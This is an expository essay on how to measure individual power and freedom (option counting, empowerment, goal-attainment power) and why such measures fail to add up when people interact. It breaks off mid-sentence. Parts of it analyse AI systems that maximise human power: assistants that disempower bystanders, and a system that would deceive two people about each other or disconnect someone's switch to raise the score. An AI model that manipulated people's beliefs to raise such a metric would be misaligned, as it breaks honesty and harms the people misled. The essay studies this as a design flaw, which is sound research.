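# Adding up people's power when people can constrain one another

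## How is one person's power measured, and when can the results be added?

A measure of power or freedom is a number representing how much a person can bring about. Economists and philosophers use such measures to compare how free people are, voting theorists use them to compare how much say different voters have, and some AI researchers want to build them into the goals of machines. Most measures apply to one person at a time, but their users often want a figure for a whole group. The obvious way to get one is to add up each person's power, but this easily goes wrong, as an example with one lamp shows.

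Suppose Ann and Ben each have a switch wired to the same lamp, which is lit only when the switches are in different positions. Wherever Ben leaves his switch, Ann can turn the lamp on or off, and Ben can do the same wherever Ann leaves hers. Each seems to control the lamp fully, which counts as one yes-or-no choice each, or two in total. But the lamp can only be on or off, so together they settle a single yes-or-no question. Adding their individual powers is therefore double counting, since the total exceeds what they can bring about together.

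The opposite failure is cancellation, where individual powers offset one another and add up to less than the people control together. This happens here if each person treats the other's switch as a coin toss and so rates their own as useless. The sum can also stay the same when control passes from one person to another. If Ann takes the only key to a shed from Ben, she gains what he loses.

People still have good reasons to want totals. A theorist who asks whether one society is freer than another needs some way to get from the freedom of individuals to the freedom of a society. Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, asks the narrower question of which society gives a particular individual more freedom, and even that depends heavily on what other people may do. Designers of voting rules want to know how much influence a rule gives out and to whom. In AI, Heitzig and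 Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a system designed to keep a total of human power high without having to infer what any particular human wants.

Leaving people out of the total is also a problem, because an assistant can then reduce their power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated assistants to raise one user's power in small grid worlds where a bystander also had places to go. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost power in 27 to 96% of the randomly generated worlds. The natural fix is to add the bystander's number to the user's, but that brings back the problem with the lamp.

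### Counting options

The simplest measure counts the options a person can choose from. The count can be expressed in bits, where one bit is one yes-or-no choice, so a person with k options has log₂ k bits. A menu of eight dishes gives a person 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one dish. If the person can also choose any of four drinks, there are 32 possible meals, or 5 bits.

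*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proves that, under three plausible axioms, the only way to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer is to count the options. Roughly, the axioms are that all one-option sets offer equal freedom, that two options offer more freedom than one, and that adding the same new option to two sets does not change which ranks higher. Pattanaik and Xu call this rule naive. It ignores how different the options are, so ten buttons that all ring the same bell count for as much as ten buttons that ring ten different bells.

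### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure meant to work even when different actions have the same result, or the same action has different results on different occasions. They were looking for a general-purpose drive for animals and robots, and they borrowed from communication theory. They treated an action as a message sent into the world, and the later state of the world as the message received. The measure is based on how much that state reveals about the action.

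Mutual information is the standard answer. Someone who has not seen Ann act is uncertain about what she did. After looking at the result, they are usually less uncertain, and mutual information is the average size of that reduction, in bits. It depends on how often Ann takes each action (if she always does the same thing, there is nothing to find out), so Klyubin and colleagues take the largest value that any mix of actions could produce:

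empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action or sequence of actions, S′ is the state that follows, I is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over the actions. In the original definition, S′ is what the agent's own sensors detect, so influence the agent cannot sense does not count. Much of the later work uses the state of the world instead.

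Ann controls a lamp with a single, faulty switch that does the opposite of what she wants one time in ten. She has two options, so option counting gives her 1 bit. Her empowerment is 1 − H(0.1), where H(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits is the uncertainty due to the fault, so she has about 0.53 bits. If the switch went wrong half the time, the lamp's state would give no information about her choice, and her empowerment would be zero. When every action has a certain result, empowerment reduces to a count again, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) noted, because it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

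*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of states an agent can bring about, which is a useful way to read the number in messier cases. Its example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid with six possible actions, where a fifth of the moves go in a random direction. Over three steps the taxi has 6³ = 216 possible action sequences, but the empowerment reported for various positions corresponds to only about 5 to 16 effective outcomes. The values are low in the corners and higher in the middle of the grid or near a waiting passenger.

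Papers differ on whether they include the maximum in the definition of empowerment. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates potential empowerment, which is the maximum, from effective empowerment, which is the information that an agent's actual behaviour carries. A hiker at the top of a mountain with many trails down has high potential empowerment even while sitting still, but has high effective empowerment only if they take different trails on different occasions. Yang and colleagues use the effective version. The potential version seems a better measure of what people *can* do, since a person with fixed habits is not powerless. From here on, "empowerment" without qualification means potential empowerment.

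Empowerment doesn't measure whether the differences a person can make are worth making. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge that an animal that can produce a flash and see it has more empowerment as a result, whether or not the flash is useful. Ji and colleagues show that when states vary continuously, an agent can have unlimited empowerment and still be almost unable to improve its results on a task. For example, a dial could have a billion distinguishable settings, or about 30 bits of empowerment, but change the temperature of a room by only a thousandth of a degree.

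### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham start from goals instead. A goal, for them, is any set of states of the world that a person might want to be in. For each goal they define a capability C, which is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is the expected capability one step later, multiplied by a discount factor a little below 1, so that C is in effect the probability of reaching the goal, marked down for delay. The calculation assumes that the person acts as someone with that goal would act, and it needs a model of what everybody else does. Individual power is then

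I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

with the sum running over all the person's possible goals, including the many that the person does not actually have. If Ann can reach any of k goals for certain and without delay, each C is 1 and the formula gives log₂ k, the same as option counting.

The reliability exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much uncertain goals count in the measure. Heitzig and Potham compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with a person who can choose between two coin tosses. In the first case the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives 1 bit of power. In the second, the person can give any one of four possible outcomes a probability of one half, so the sum is 4 × (½)^ζ. With ζ = 1 this sum is also 2, so the two people have equal power. With ζ = 2 it is 1, so the person with the coin tosses has 0 bits. Their axioms require ζ to be above 1, on the ground that a few sure goals are worth more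 than many doubtful ones.

The recommended value of ζ is 2, mainly for symmetry. When chance alone picks among k outcomes, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, so setting ζ = 2 makes it the negative of the score for full control. This is a neat convention, but it doesn't seem to give people with a different intuition about risk a reason to adopt it.

The three measures give quite different results for the same simple situations. The last column uses ζ = 2, does not account for delay and includes only goals about the final outcome.

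| Situation | Options, in bits | Empowerment, in bits | Goal-attainment power, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch that works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A switch that does the opposite one time in ten | 1 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| A choice between two coin tosses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A dead switch, with the lamp on or off at random | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Empowerment gives the maximum score to the choice between coin tosses, because the result always shows which coin the person tossed. The negative number in the last row looks odd, and Heitzig and Potham's full definition avoids it by requiring that some goal already holds in every state, including the present one.

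Unlike the other two measures, goal-attainment power also allows for human error. Suppose Ann is twenty times as likely to select the option she wants as any particular wrong one. With 4 options she has about 1.6 bits of power, and with 19 she has about 2.4. With 100 options she makes so many mistakes that her power falls to about 1.5 bits. An AI system that maximised goal-attainment power would therefore stop giving her more options at around 19, whereas one that maximised empowerment would keep adding them.

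### When the numbers add

Now give each of n people a room of their own with k options in it, and let nothing that anyone does have any effect in another room. Every combination of choices can occur, so there are kⁿ joint outcomes, and

log₂ kⁿ = n log₂ k

A measure of power is additive when the group's power is exactly the sum of its members' powers. If three people each control a lamp that can be on or off, each has two options, or 1 bit of power. Together they can produce eight patterns of light, or 3 bits. The numbers of options multiply (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), but their logarithms add, so measuring power in bits makes it additive here.

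Empowerment adds in the same case, because the capacity of two communication channels that do not affect each other is the sum of their capacities. Two people with a faulty lamp each have 0.53 bits apiece and 1.06 together. For goal-attainment power, suppose Ann can reach her goals with capabilities x₁, x₂ and so on, and Ben can reach his with y₁, y₂ and so on. If a joint goal is simply one of hers and one of his, the capability for the pair is the product, and the sum over all pairs splits in two:

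Σ Σ (xᵢ yⱼ)^ζ = (Σ xᵢ^ζ) × (Σ yⱼ^ζ)

Take logarithms and the two powers add.

Heitzig and Potham built this property into their measure through an axiom, which states that when a single person faces two situations that do not interact, the person's power must be the sum of the powers in each. This axiom forces them to use the logarithm. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, called that choice somewhat arbitrary. They do not require the powers of several people to add in this way, and instead combine them in an inequality-averse total, where a gain counts for more the less power its recipient has.

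Even when people are in separate rooms, their individual powers may not add up to their joint power. Suppose Ann and Ben have a lamp each, and the possible joint goals include "the lamps match" and "the lamps differ". Together they can reach six goals for certain, the four on-off patterns and these two, which gives them about 2.6 bits of power. Each of them alone has 1 bit over a single lamp, so adding their powers gives only 2 bits. Adding is exact only when every possible joint goal is also a combination of separate goals, one for each person.

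Every difficulty with power totals comes from a departure from this case, and such departures are common. Bervoets imagines a man who walks in a forest each weekend until a new law lets his neighbours hunt there. He has lost no options, since he can still go for his walk, but he might now be shot. Interaction can also help people. When a country that allowed only traditional medicine lets its doctors practise modern medicine, their patients may live longer, even though the patients' own options have not changed. A sum of option counts includes the gains in options for the hunters and doctors but leaves out the effects on the walker and the patients.

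For empowerment, the limits on adding have an exact form. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, treat a shared environment as a "choke point" through which the effects of everyone's actions have to pass. Write A and B for two people's actions, R for the state that results, and P_A and P_B for the amounts of information that each person can get through. Then

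- P_A ≤ I(A; R | B)
- P_B ≤ I(B; R | A)
- P_A + P_B ≤ I(A, B; R)

The vertical bar means the other person's action is already known. When the two people are in separate rooms, the third limit equals the sum of the first two, so it adds no further restriction. For the two-switch lamp, each of the three limits is at most 1 bit. Ann can have the whole bit if Ben leaves his switch alone, or they can share it, but they cannot have a bit each. The plain sum adds the first two limits and leaves out the third.

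People's joint power also has more than one value, because it depends on whether they coordinate. Suppose Ann and Ben each press left or right. Two lefts give a red light, two rights give a green one, and a mismatch gives one of the two colours at random. Together they can send at most half a bit of information to the light if they choose independently, and a whole bit if they agree beforehand. Capdepuy and colleagues used a computer to explore a space of about 1.5 million small two-person worlds, and coordination never more than doubled joint power in the worlds they tried.

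## What are others assumed to do when one person's power is computed?

The two-switch lamp gave Ann one bit of power when Ben left his switch alone, and none when he tossed a coin for it. Both figures are right. The wiring settles what happens for each pair of switch positions, but it doesn't settle what Ann's choice does, because that depends on Ben. To find the chance that the lamp lights when Ann turns her switch on, someone has to average over the things Ben might do:

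P(y | a) = Σ P(b) × P(y | a, b)

Here a is Ann's action, b is Ben's, y is the outcome, and the sum runs over everything Ben could do. The wiring determines the last factor, but P(b), the probability that Ben does b, has to come from somewhere else. P(b) drops out only when Ben's switch makes no difference. Every number for one person's power over a shared outcome therefore includes an assumption about other people, even if it is unstated.

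In a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, Stavrianos illustrates this with a team project. Whatever you want from the project, how well you can expect to do depends on your teammates. You can do best if they follow all your instructions, worst if they sabotage you, and usually somewhere in between if they pursue their own aims. The post therefore defines your power relative to a full list of everyone's strategies. Your power is the best result you could get if everyone else kept to the strategies on the list, averaged over the goals you might have. Alex Turner, who supervised the work, explained in the comments that he had first tried defining power as the ability to get one's way against everybody's best efforts, but had decided that this wasn't quite right. A commenter replied that the new definition creates another hard problem, which is finding out what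 strategies people are following.

The main candidates for what others do are these:

- They keep to one known course of action, such as leaving the switch on.
- They act at random. Voting theorists often assume this, and so did the simulated assistant of Yang and colleagues when it predicted the bystander's moves.
- They are in equilibrium, so that each does what is best by their own lights given what the rest do.
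- They behave as a model learned from past observations predicts.
- They do whatever hurts the person most, so that only guaranteed power counts.

### Several answers for one lamp

Ann and Ben each have a switch, and a lamp lights only if both switches are on. Ann has 1 bit of empowerment if Ben always leaves his switch on, and none if he always leaves it off. If he sets it by tossing a fair coin, the lamp never lights when her switch is off and lights half the time when it is on, which gives her 0.32 bits. If a model trained on Ben's past behaviour predicts that his switch will be on nine times in ten, she has 0.76 bits.

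Totals vary just as much. If both people habitually leave their switches on, each has 1 bit and the plain sum is 2, although the lamp has only two states. If both habitually leave them off, the sum is 0, although together they could still light the lamp. An assistant told to maximise this sum could therefore raise it from 0 to 2 by changing people's habits, without changing the wiring. Some of that gain, though at most one bit, is real, because a neighbour who leaves a switch on makes yours useful.

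Another drawback of a learned model is that it shows what people do but not why. If Ben leaves his switch on only because Ann has threatened him, her computed power is as high as if he did it out of kindness. The model may also be wrong. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could give an AI system a convenient but inaccurate picture of human behaviour and lead it into wishful thinking about how much power people have.

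Assuming an equilibrium may not give a single answer, though it sounds less arbitrary. In the earlier example of the lamp that is lit only when the switches differ, suppose that Ann and Ben each want the lamp to carry as much information as possible about their own moves. If Ben keeps still, Ann does best by tossing a coin for her switch. Ben then can't gain anything by moving, so this is an equilibrium in which she has 1 bit and he has 0. The reverse is also an equilibrium, as is the case where both toss coins and neither has any power. Choosing among these requires a further assumption.

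### Others as noise and others as known

Suppose now that Ann and Ben each set their switch by an independent coin toss. Write A and B for their moves and Y for the outcome. We can score Ann's power as I(A; Y), which treats Ben's unseen move as noise, or as I(A; Y | B), which treats his move as known. Both are versions of effective empowerment because the probabilities of the moves are fixed.

Joint power lies between the two sums. An identity called the chain rule splits the joint information into a part for Ann and a remainder for Ben:

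I(A, B; Y) = I(A; Y) + I(B; Y | A)

If the two moves are independent, seeing Ann's move gives no information about Ben's by itself, but it can make the outcome easier to interpret. So I(B; Y | A) is at least as large as I(B; Y), and in the same way I(A; Y | B) is at least as large as I(A; Y). Replace Ben's term in the chain rule by the smaller quantity, or Ann's by the larger one, and the result is

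I(A; Y) + I(B; Y) ≤ I(A, B; Y) ≤ I(A; Y | B) + I(B; Y | A)

Adding up people's powers undercounts what they control together if each person's power is computed by treating others' actions as noise, and overcounts it if those actions are treated as known. The size of the error depends on how people's actions combine to produce outcomes.

| What the switches do | Sum with the other as noise, in bits | Joint power, in bits | Sum with the other as known, in bits |
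|---|---|---|---|
| Each controls a separate lamp | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A display shows how many switches are on | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| One lamp, lit only if both are on | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| One lamp, lit if they are different | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With two people, joint power is halfway between the two sums. It differs from each by I(A; B | Y), which is how much the two moves reveal about each other to someone who has seen the outcome. Averaging the sums therefore gives joint power for pairs, but it fails for larger groups. If three people each have a switch that flips the same lamp, the sums are 0 and 3 bits, which average 1.5, while joint power is 1 bit. The chain rule gives an exact total for any number of people, but it requires crediting them in some order. For the lamp that is lit if two switches differ, the whole bit goes to whoever is credited last.

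An assistant that maximised one of these sums would act on the sum's errors. Suppose it could disconnect Ben's switch from that lamp, so that Ann alone controlled it. Joint power would stay at 1 bit. The sum that treats others as noise would rise from 0 to 1, so an assistant maximising it would disconnect Ben. The sum that treats others as known would fall from 2 to 1, so an assistant maximising that sum would leave the wiring alone. But it would also gain nothing by giving two people who share a lamp a second one, because the sum is the same whether they share one lamp or have one each.

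The inequality depends on the moves being independent. If Ann and Ben agree to set both switches by a single coin toss, the lamp that needs both switches shows how the coin fell, and therefore where each switch was. Treating others as noise then gives a total of 2 bits. Treating others as known gives 0, because once one switch is known, the lamp adds no information about the other. Joint power is 1 bit, so treating others as noise now overstates it and treating others as known understates it, the reverse of what happens when moves are independent.

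The probabilities of people's actions also need to stay the same from one person's calculation to the next. The total of 2 bits for people who habitually leave their switches on came from varying Ann's switch while Ben's stayed on, then varying Ben's while Ann's stayed on. Potential empowerment makes this mistake easy because it maximises over each person's actions separately. If people act independently and one uses the same probabilities for every calculation, treating others as noise can undercount the total but never overcount it.

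### What coordination adds

Joint power can also depend on whether people coordinate, as in the example of the red and green light. Capdepuy and colleagues call the maximum joint power of two agents the total capacity when they choose independently, and the joint capacity when they may correlate their moves. For the lamp that is lit if the switches differ, both capacities are 1 bit. For the display that counts how many switches are on, total capacity is 1.5 bits and joint capacity is about 1.585. If each agent independently tosses a coin, the middle reading comes up half the time, but agents who coordinate slightly can make all three readings equally likely.

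That small gain, about 0.085 bits of joint power, is larger than the correlation the agents need to achieve it, which is about 0.082 bits. Capdepuy and colleagues had expected the gain never to exceed the amount of correlation. It did not in most of the channels they sampled, but they could not explain the exceptions.

In another experiment, two agents move along a row of tiles, and only one can occupy a tile at a time. If both try to enter the same empty tile, one is chosen at random to get it. When the agents can only move left or right, their joint power is 2 bits from every starting position tested, even when they stand side by side and can block each other. When they can also stay put, their joint power depends on the distance between them.

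| Starting position, with three moves each | Acting independently, in bits | Coordinating, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| One empty tile between them | 2.92 | 3 |
| Two empty tiles between them | 3.17 | 3.17 |

Two agents with three moves each and no way to collide would together have 2 × log₂ 3, or about 3.17 bits. Standing side by side reduces this total by about 0.67 bits, and coordination recovers only about 0.08 of them. The rest of the loss comes from sharing the space, and no agreement about how to move can undo it.

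Whether the extra power from coordination belongs to the agents is debatable, because they need a shared guide, such as a clock or a plan, to coordinate. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that coordinated agents send no more information than independent ones once one subtracts what an observer could infer from that guide. Suppose Ann and Ben press whichever button a street signal indicates. Their effect on the world is perfectly orderly, but someone who can see the signal learns nothing about them from that effect. The extra control is plausibly theirs if they drew up the plan themselves, but if someone else runs the signal, it is plausibly that person's.

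A common signal can still help each of them individually, because it lets them take turns. With the lamp that is lit if the switches differ, Ann and Ben could use a clock to take turns, each keeping still while the other chooses. Each then has 1 bit half the time and 0 the other half, which averages half a bit each, so the plain sum equals joint power. If they both tossed coins without the clock, each would have 0 bits.

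For this reason, Capdepuy and colleagues expect agents that seek empowerment to start coordinating of their own accord, or to move to places where they don't interfere with each other. Capdepuy (2011), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, reports that when several agents maximise empowerment, they form complex spatial structures and sometimes synchronise in ways that could amount to cooperation. But *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites work in which agents without a joint plan couldn't predict one another, so each acted as noise that lowered the others' empowerment. It concludes that the outcome depends on how well one agent can predict the others, and on how far the others follow its cues or orders.

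### Pendulums and flocks

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat other agents as noise, but let the amount of noise depend on what those agents are trying to do. In their model, an agent's actions are a signal sent to its own future state, and everyone else's actions interfere with that signal. Each agent has its own receiver, whereas in Capdepuy and colleagues' model all agents act on one shared state. A "sensor" picks out the part of an agent's future state that the agent wants to influence, such as its position or heading.

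When that part is a single number, an agent's empowerment is

½ log₂ (1 + S / (N + J))

where S is the strength of the agent's own effect, N is the noise in its sensor and J is the interference from others. An agent with S = 15 and N = 1 has 2 bits if nobody interferes. If the others add interference of J = 4, it has 1 bit. It can raise its score by increasing its own effect, but also by reducing the effect that others have on it.

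J is hard to compute because it depends on how the others act, which in turn depends on the interference they face. Shah and colleagues first approximate the system by a linear one, which shows how strongly each agent's pushes affect every agent's later state. Each agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among different kinds of push, and it puts most where its effect is strong relative to the noise. Engineers call this procedure water-filling. One agent works out its best allocation while the others' allocations stay fixed, then the next agent does the same, and this repeats until no allocation changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise its own empowerment by changing only its own allocation.

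This equilibrium applies only to the hypothetical pushes used to measure power. When an agent chooses an actual move, it assumes that the other agents do nothing at this step and picks the move that leads to the state where its empowerment is highest.

In the simplest test, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge. Each agent controlled one pendulum and sensed only that pendulum's angle. Upright is a good position for an agent of this kind, because a small push there makes a large difference to where the pendulum goes next. Shah and colleagues varied the strength of the two motors. When one was much stronger, its agent usually swung upright and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When the motors were similar in strength, both agents could rise. Both then had high empowerment, though each generally had less than a dominant agent.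 With a torque below about 0.5, neither agent reached the upright position.

So a strong agent that cares only about its own empowerment has a reason to prefer domination to sharing. Domination would not always maximise the plain sum of the two agents' empowerment, because the weaker agent may gain more from rising than the stronger one loses. Shah and colleagues also ran a version where the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment, helping it up through the same tendon that a dominating agent used to hold the other down. The left-hand agent then reached the upright position over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some that were too weak under purely selfish control. The more powerful the helper's motor, the weaker the left-hand agent could be and still rise.

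The larger test used a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn towards the direction of their neighbours. When the agents followed only this tendency, they all ended up facing the same way, and their average empowerment fell steadily because neighbours pulled back any agent that tried to turn. When each agent could also steer to maximise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In a separate run, 99 agents maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose as it moved against the rest, while the others gave up their own freedom of direction and lined up.

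Whether empowerment works against consensus in a group depends on what the agents sense. These agents sensed only their own heading. Shah and colleagues note that an earlier and closely related objective, which rewarded agents for the variety of things they might come to see, produced flocks that stayed together and aligned. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* describes agents with density sensors, which clustered because they could only get varied readings near other agents. When agents sense only their heading, though, two streams moving in different directions have a higher average empowerment than a flock that has settled on one direction. They also have a higher total, since the number of agents is fixed.

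This method is safer in one respect than a sum that treats others as known. The measuring equilibrium uses one set of independent pushes for the whole group, so the lower half of the inequality applies, and the sum of the agents' empowerments cannot exceed the information their pushes jointly carry into the group's future state, though the sum can be much smaller.

### People with unknown goals

People usually act for reasons, so treating their behaviour as noise discards useful information. But a designer who does not want an AI system to guess what anyone wants cannot use those reasons directly. Heitzig and Potham instead model how each person would act for every goal they might have, and then average over those goals. One of their axioms states that Ann's capability to reach a goal must depend on other people's behaviour averaged in this way.

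Suppose Ben is equally likely to want light or darkness from the lamp that needs both switches. He turns his switch on for light and off for darkness, so to Ann his choice is like a coin toss. If she wants darkness, she can always get it, and if she wants light, her chance is one half. With ζ = 2 and no delay, her goal-attainment power is log₂ (1 + ¼), or about 0.32 bits, which happens to equal her empowerment against a coin toss. With the lamp that is lit if the switches differ, each of her goals has a chance of one half whatever she does, so her goal-attainment power is −1 bit, the same as with a dead switch.

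Averaging over people's possible goals can still give definite predictions of their behaviour. An AI system that doesn't know where any driver is going might still be confident that nearly all of them will keep to the right, because people follow that norm whatever their destination. Heitzig and Potham use this example to argue that the system would follow the norm too, and so avoid collisions that would reduce people's power. The assumption therefore favours norms that make people's behaviour predictable while leaving their goals varied.

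Drawing people's goals independently works less well when they share a purpose. Suppose a couple always want the same thing from the lamp that needs both switches, and both know this. They can have light or darkness whenever they like, so each has 1 bit of power. If the AI system draws their goals independently, it gives each of them only 0.32 bits, because it allows for cases where one wants light and the other wants darkness. It would therefore put a high value on providing a second lamp, which the couple could easily do without.

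The 2025 version of the theory also separates what a person expects of others from what those others do. Heitzig and Potham give each person fixed beliefs about how other people behave, including the social norms they follow. These beliefs, together with habit and some rate of error, determine how the person acts for each goal. The AI system then works out how often the person would succeed, using its own estimate of what the others will do. If Ann wrongly thinks that Ben's switch is always off, she acts on that belief, but her power depends on the switch's actual setting.

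Assuming an equilibrium would require people's expectations to be correct. Heitzig and Potham avoid this assumption partly because people are often wrong about one another, and partly because a situation can have several equilibria, as in the lamp example. With fixed beliefs, the system can compute each person's behaviour separately before it chooses its own.

For the AI system, by contrast, the 2025 version assumes that a person prepares for the worst action the system has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham assume this to give the system a reason to make commitments, and say it "is not for realism". Suppose a robot can do task A or task B, and Ann has two unlabelled buttons. Since she can't count on either button doing anything for her, in the model she presses one at random. If the robot plans to respond to the buttons without telling her how, her score is −1 bit, which is worse than the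 0 bits she gets if it just does one of the tasks. If it promises that one button means A and the other means B, her score can be up to 1 bit, so a robot that maximises her power will label the buttons.

The 2026 version takes the model of human behaviour as given and keeps separate beliefs only as an example of how to build one. This makes the theory more general, but it leaves much to be decided in the model, where the choice of assumption is easier to overlook.

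### Changing what people expect of one another

If a person's power depends on what others do, and others act on their beliefs, a system can raise people's power by changing those beliefs. Heitzig and Potham work through a case in which two people each have one goal and can cooperate or defect.

| What the two people do | Chance that each reaches their goal |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 and 3/4 |
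| One defects, the other cooperates | 1 for the defector, 1/3 for the cooperator |
| Both defect | 1/6 and 1/6 |

Each person does better by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do. If they expect the other to defect, cooperating gives them a chance of 1/3 rather than 1/6, and if they expect the other to cooperate, defecting gives them a chance of 1 rather than 3/4. So if both predict each other correctly and neither randomizes, one defects and the other cooperates.

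Suppose an AI system can choose what each person believes. If it convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each has a chance of 3/4, though they expected only 1/3. The total that Heitzig and Potham recommend is higher here than in either equilibrium, so a system that maximises it would deceive both people.

The incentive to deceive people comes from scoring them on what they achieve, whether or not they understand the situation they are in. It doesn't depend on the total's aversion to inequality, because a plain sum also improves when both people are deceived. With ζ = 2, the two people have powers of 0 and about −3.2 bits in equilibrium, and about −0.8 bits each when both are deceived, so the sum rises from −3.2 to −1.7. The average chance of success rises too, from 2/3 to 3/4.

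Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this is a fault. They say the system would manipulate people's beliefs only when doing so increased their total power, and suggest that the better result might justify it. One reason to doubt this is that the benefit lasts only while people are mistaken. Each person would defect if they knew the other was about to cooperate, so if the situation kept recurring, the system would have to stop them learning from experience. If both came to expect cooperation, both would defect, which is the worst result.

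The remedy suggested in both versions of the theory is a penalty that grows with the distance between what people believe about each other and what the system's own model predicts. Heitzig and Potham add that this would also encourage the system to share its model of human behaviour with the people concerned. But the system would still deceive people if it expected a gain in power large enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty also depends on the system's own predictions, so if those are wrong, the system would have a reason to talk people out of correct beliefs.

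## When is one person's gain in power another's loss?

A total of people's powers is only informative if it can change. Many political thinkers have believed that it can't, because whatever power one person gains, someone else must lose. In game theory terms, they think power is zero-sum. Some philosophers make a similar claim about freedom.

Thomas Hobbes gave an early argument for this view in *The Elements of Law*, written in 1640. He wrote that one man's power hinders another's, so power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another", and that equal powers that oppose each other destroy each other. By this definition, two people's powers always add up to zero. If Ann has a strength of 5 and Ben has 3, her power is 2 and his is −2. If both become twice as strong, their powers are 4 and −4, which still add up to zero.

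In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", with no mention of anyone else. As Read points out in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (2012), nothing in this definition makes one person's power come at another's expense. The conflict comes from the circumstances Hobbes describes, where people want scarce things and have no reliable law to protect them, so attacking first is safest. Under a settled government, one person could gain power in Hobbes's sense without another losing it.

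Later writers often built the zero-sum view into their methods. The political scientist William Riker admitted that people in a democracy have interests in common, but ignored them to study how to win. Robert Dahl defined A's power over B as A's ability to get B to do something B would not otherwise do. That could include good teaching, but researchers who used this definition mostly looked for power in open conflicts, where one side wins and the other loses. John Mearsheimer, a theorist of international relations, holds that states try to maximise their *share* of world power, and shares add up to 1 even if every state becomes able to do more.

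### Creating power

The best-known attack on the zero-sum view came out of a dispute about American politics. In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small, irresponsible class was accumulating power in the United States. In *The Distribution of Power in American Society* (1957), another sociologist, Talcott Parsons, disputed some of Mills's facts and also objected to his idea of power. Parsons thought Mills saw power only as a means for one group to get what it wants by stopping another from getting what it wants. He compared power to wealth. People compete for shares of it, but someone also has to produce it, and a society that produces more can achieve more of its common goals.

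In *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963), Parsons compared governments to banks. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, and the bank lends the money to firms whose investments can make everyone richer. Similarly, citizens accept new obligations to a government, which can then do things it could not do before. His example is the New Deal, which expanded the American government's role in the economy in the 1930s. But a bank may collapse if too many depositors want their money at once, and Parsons thought the accusations of the McCarthy era had similarly shrunk political power by undermining trust. When a government merely carries on its routines, no new power appears, and one person's gain is another's loss. Parsons considered this a special case, like an economy with no net investment.

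Read accepts that power can grow, but objects that Parsons never explains who gets it. An economist who made the same omission could track a country's GDP but not its median household income. The sociologist Michael Mann drew on Parsons to describe the first states. These states created a great deal of new power, but Mann thinks that most of their inhabitants lost out because they could no longer leave. So growth in collective power does not refute Mills, since an elite can take the whole increase and more. *`Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968) is harsher, arguing that Parsons's view is at least as partisan as the one he wanted to replace.

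Read looks for a theory between two extremes. At one extreme, any growth in collective power counts as an improvement, even if only a few people benefit. At the other, a change counts as an improvement only if everyone gains, including the people who are already most powerful, which would rule out every reform. A plain sum is close to the first extreme, because a large enough gain for a few people can outweigh losses for everybody else. An inequality-averse total gives such gains less weight, but it can still rise when the most powerful people lose power.

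The answer also depends on whose power is counted. The dictionary entry *collective and distributive power* explains Parsons's distinction between A's power over B and the power that A and B have together, which they may use over a third party. Ann and Ben can work together to hold back a flood without anyone losing power. If they work together to take Carol's land, they both gain power, but the total for all three may not rise.

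### Power as a positional good

The economist Ugo Pagano, in *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, argues that power over people, unlike wealth, is zero-sum. He asks what happens to Friday when Robinson Crusoe consumes something. If it is a private good, such as a fish, Friday gets none of what Robinson eats, and if it is a public good, such as the light of a beacon, Friday gets as much as Robinson. But Robinson can give orders only if Friday has to take them, and Pagano counts this as a negative amount of power for Friday. He calls goods of this kind positional.

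In the simplest case, a master has +1 unit of power and a servant has −1, so the sum is zero. Pagano also describes goods where one person's advantage is a disadvantage for everyone else, like a football team's lead in a league. In a group of n people, the amounts then add up to 1 − (n − 1), or 2 − n, which is negative if there are more than two people. National security can be a public good inside a country and a positional good between rivals, because what makes one nation safer may make the other less safe. Each side has a reason to spend more, but if both do, they may end up in the same relative position with less money.

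These sums depend on treating subjection as negative power. The political scientist David Baldwin, whom Read discusses, notes that A's ability to influence B can grow at the same time as B's ability to influence A. Suppose two firms become each other's main supplier. Total power increases if we count only the power each gains over the other, but stays the same if we also subtract each firm's dependence. Either way, Pagano's argument applies only to power over others, not to abilities like heating one's own house.

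### A theorem about opposed goals

Stavrianos and Turner make part of the zero-sum view precise. They use POWER, in capitals, for the measure described earlier, a player's best expected reward given everyone else's strategies. They apply it to constant-sum games, where the players' rewards add up to the same number c whatever anyone does. In chess, for example, one player's win is the other's loss.

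For each player i, split POWER into two parts:

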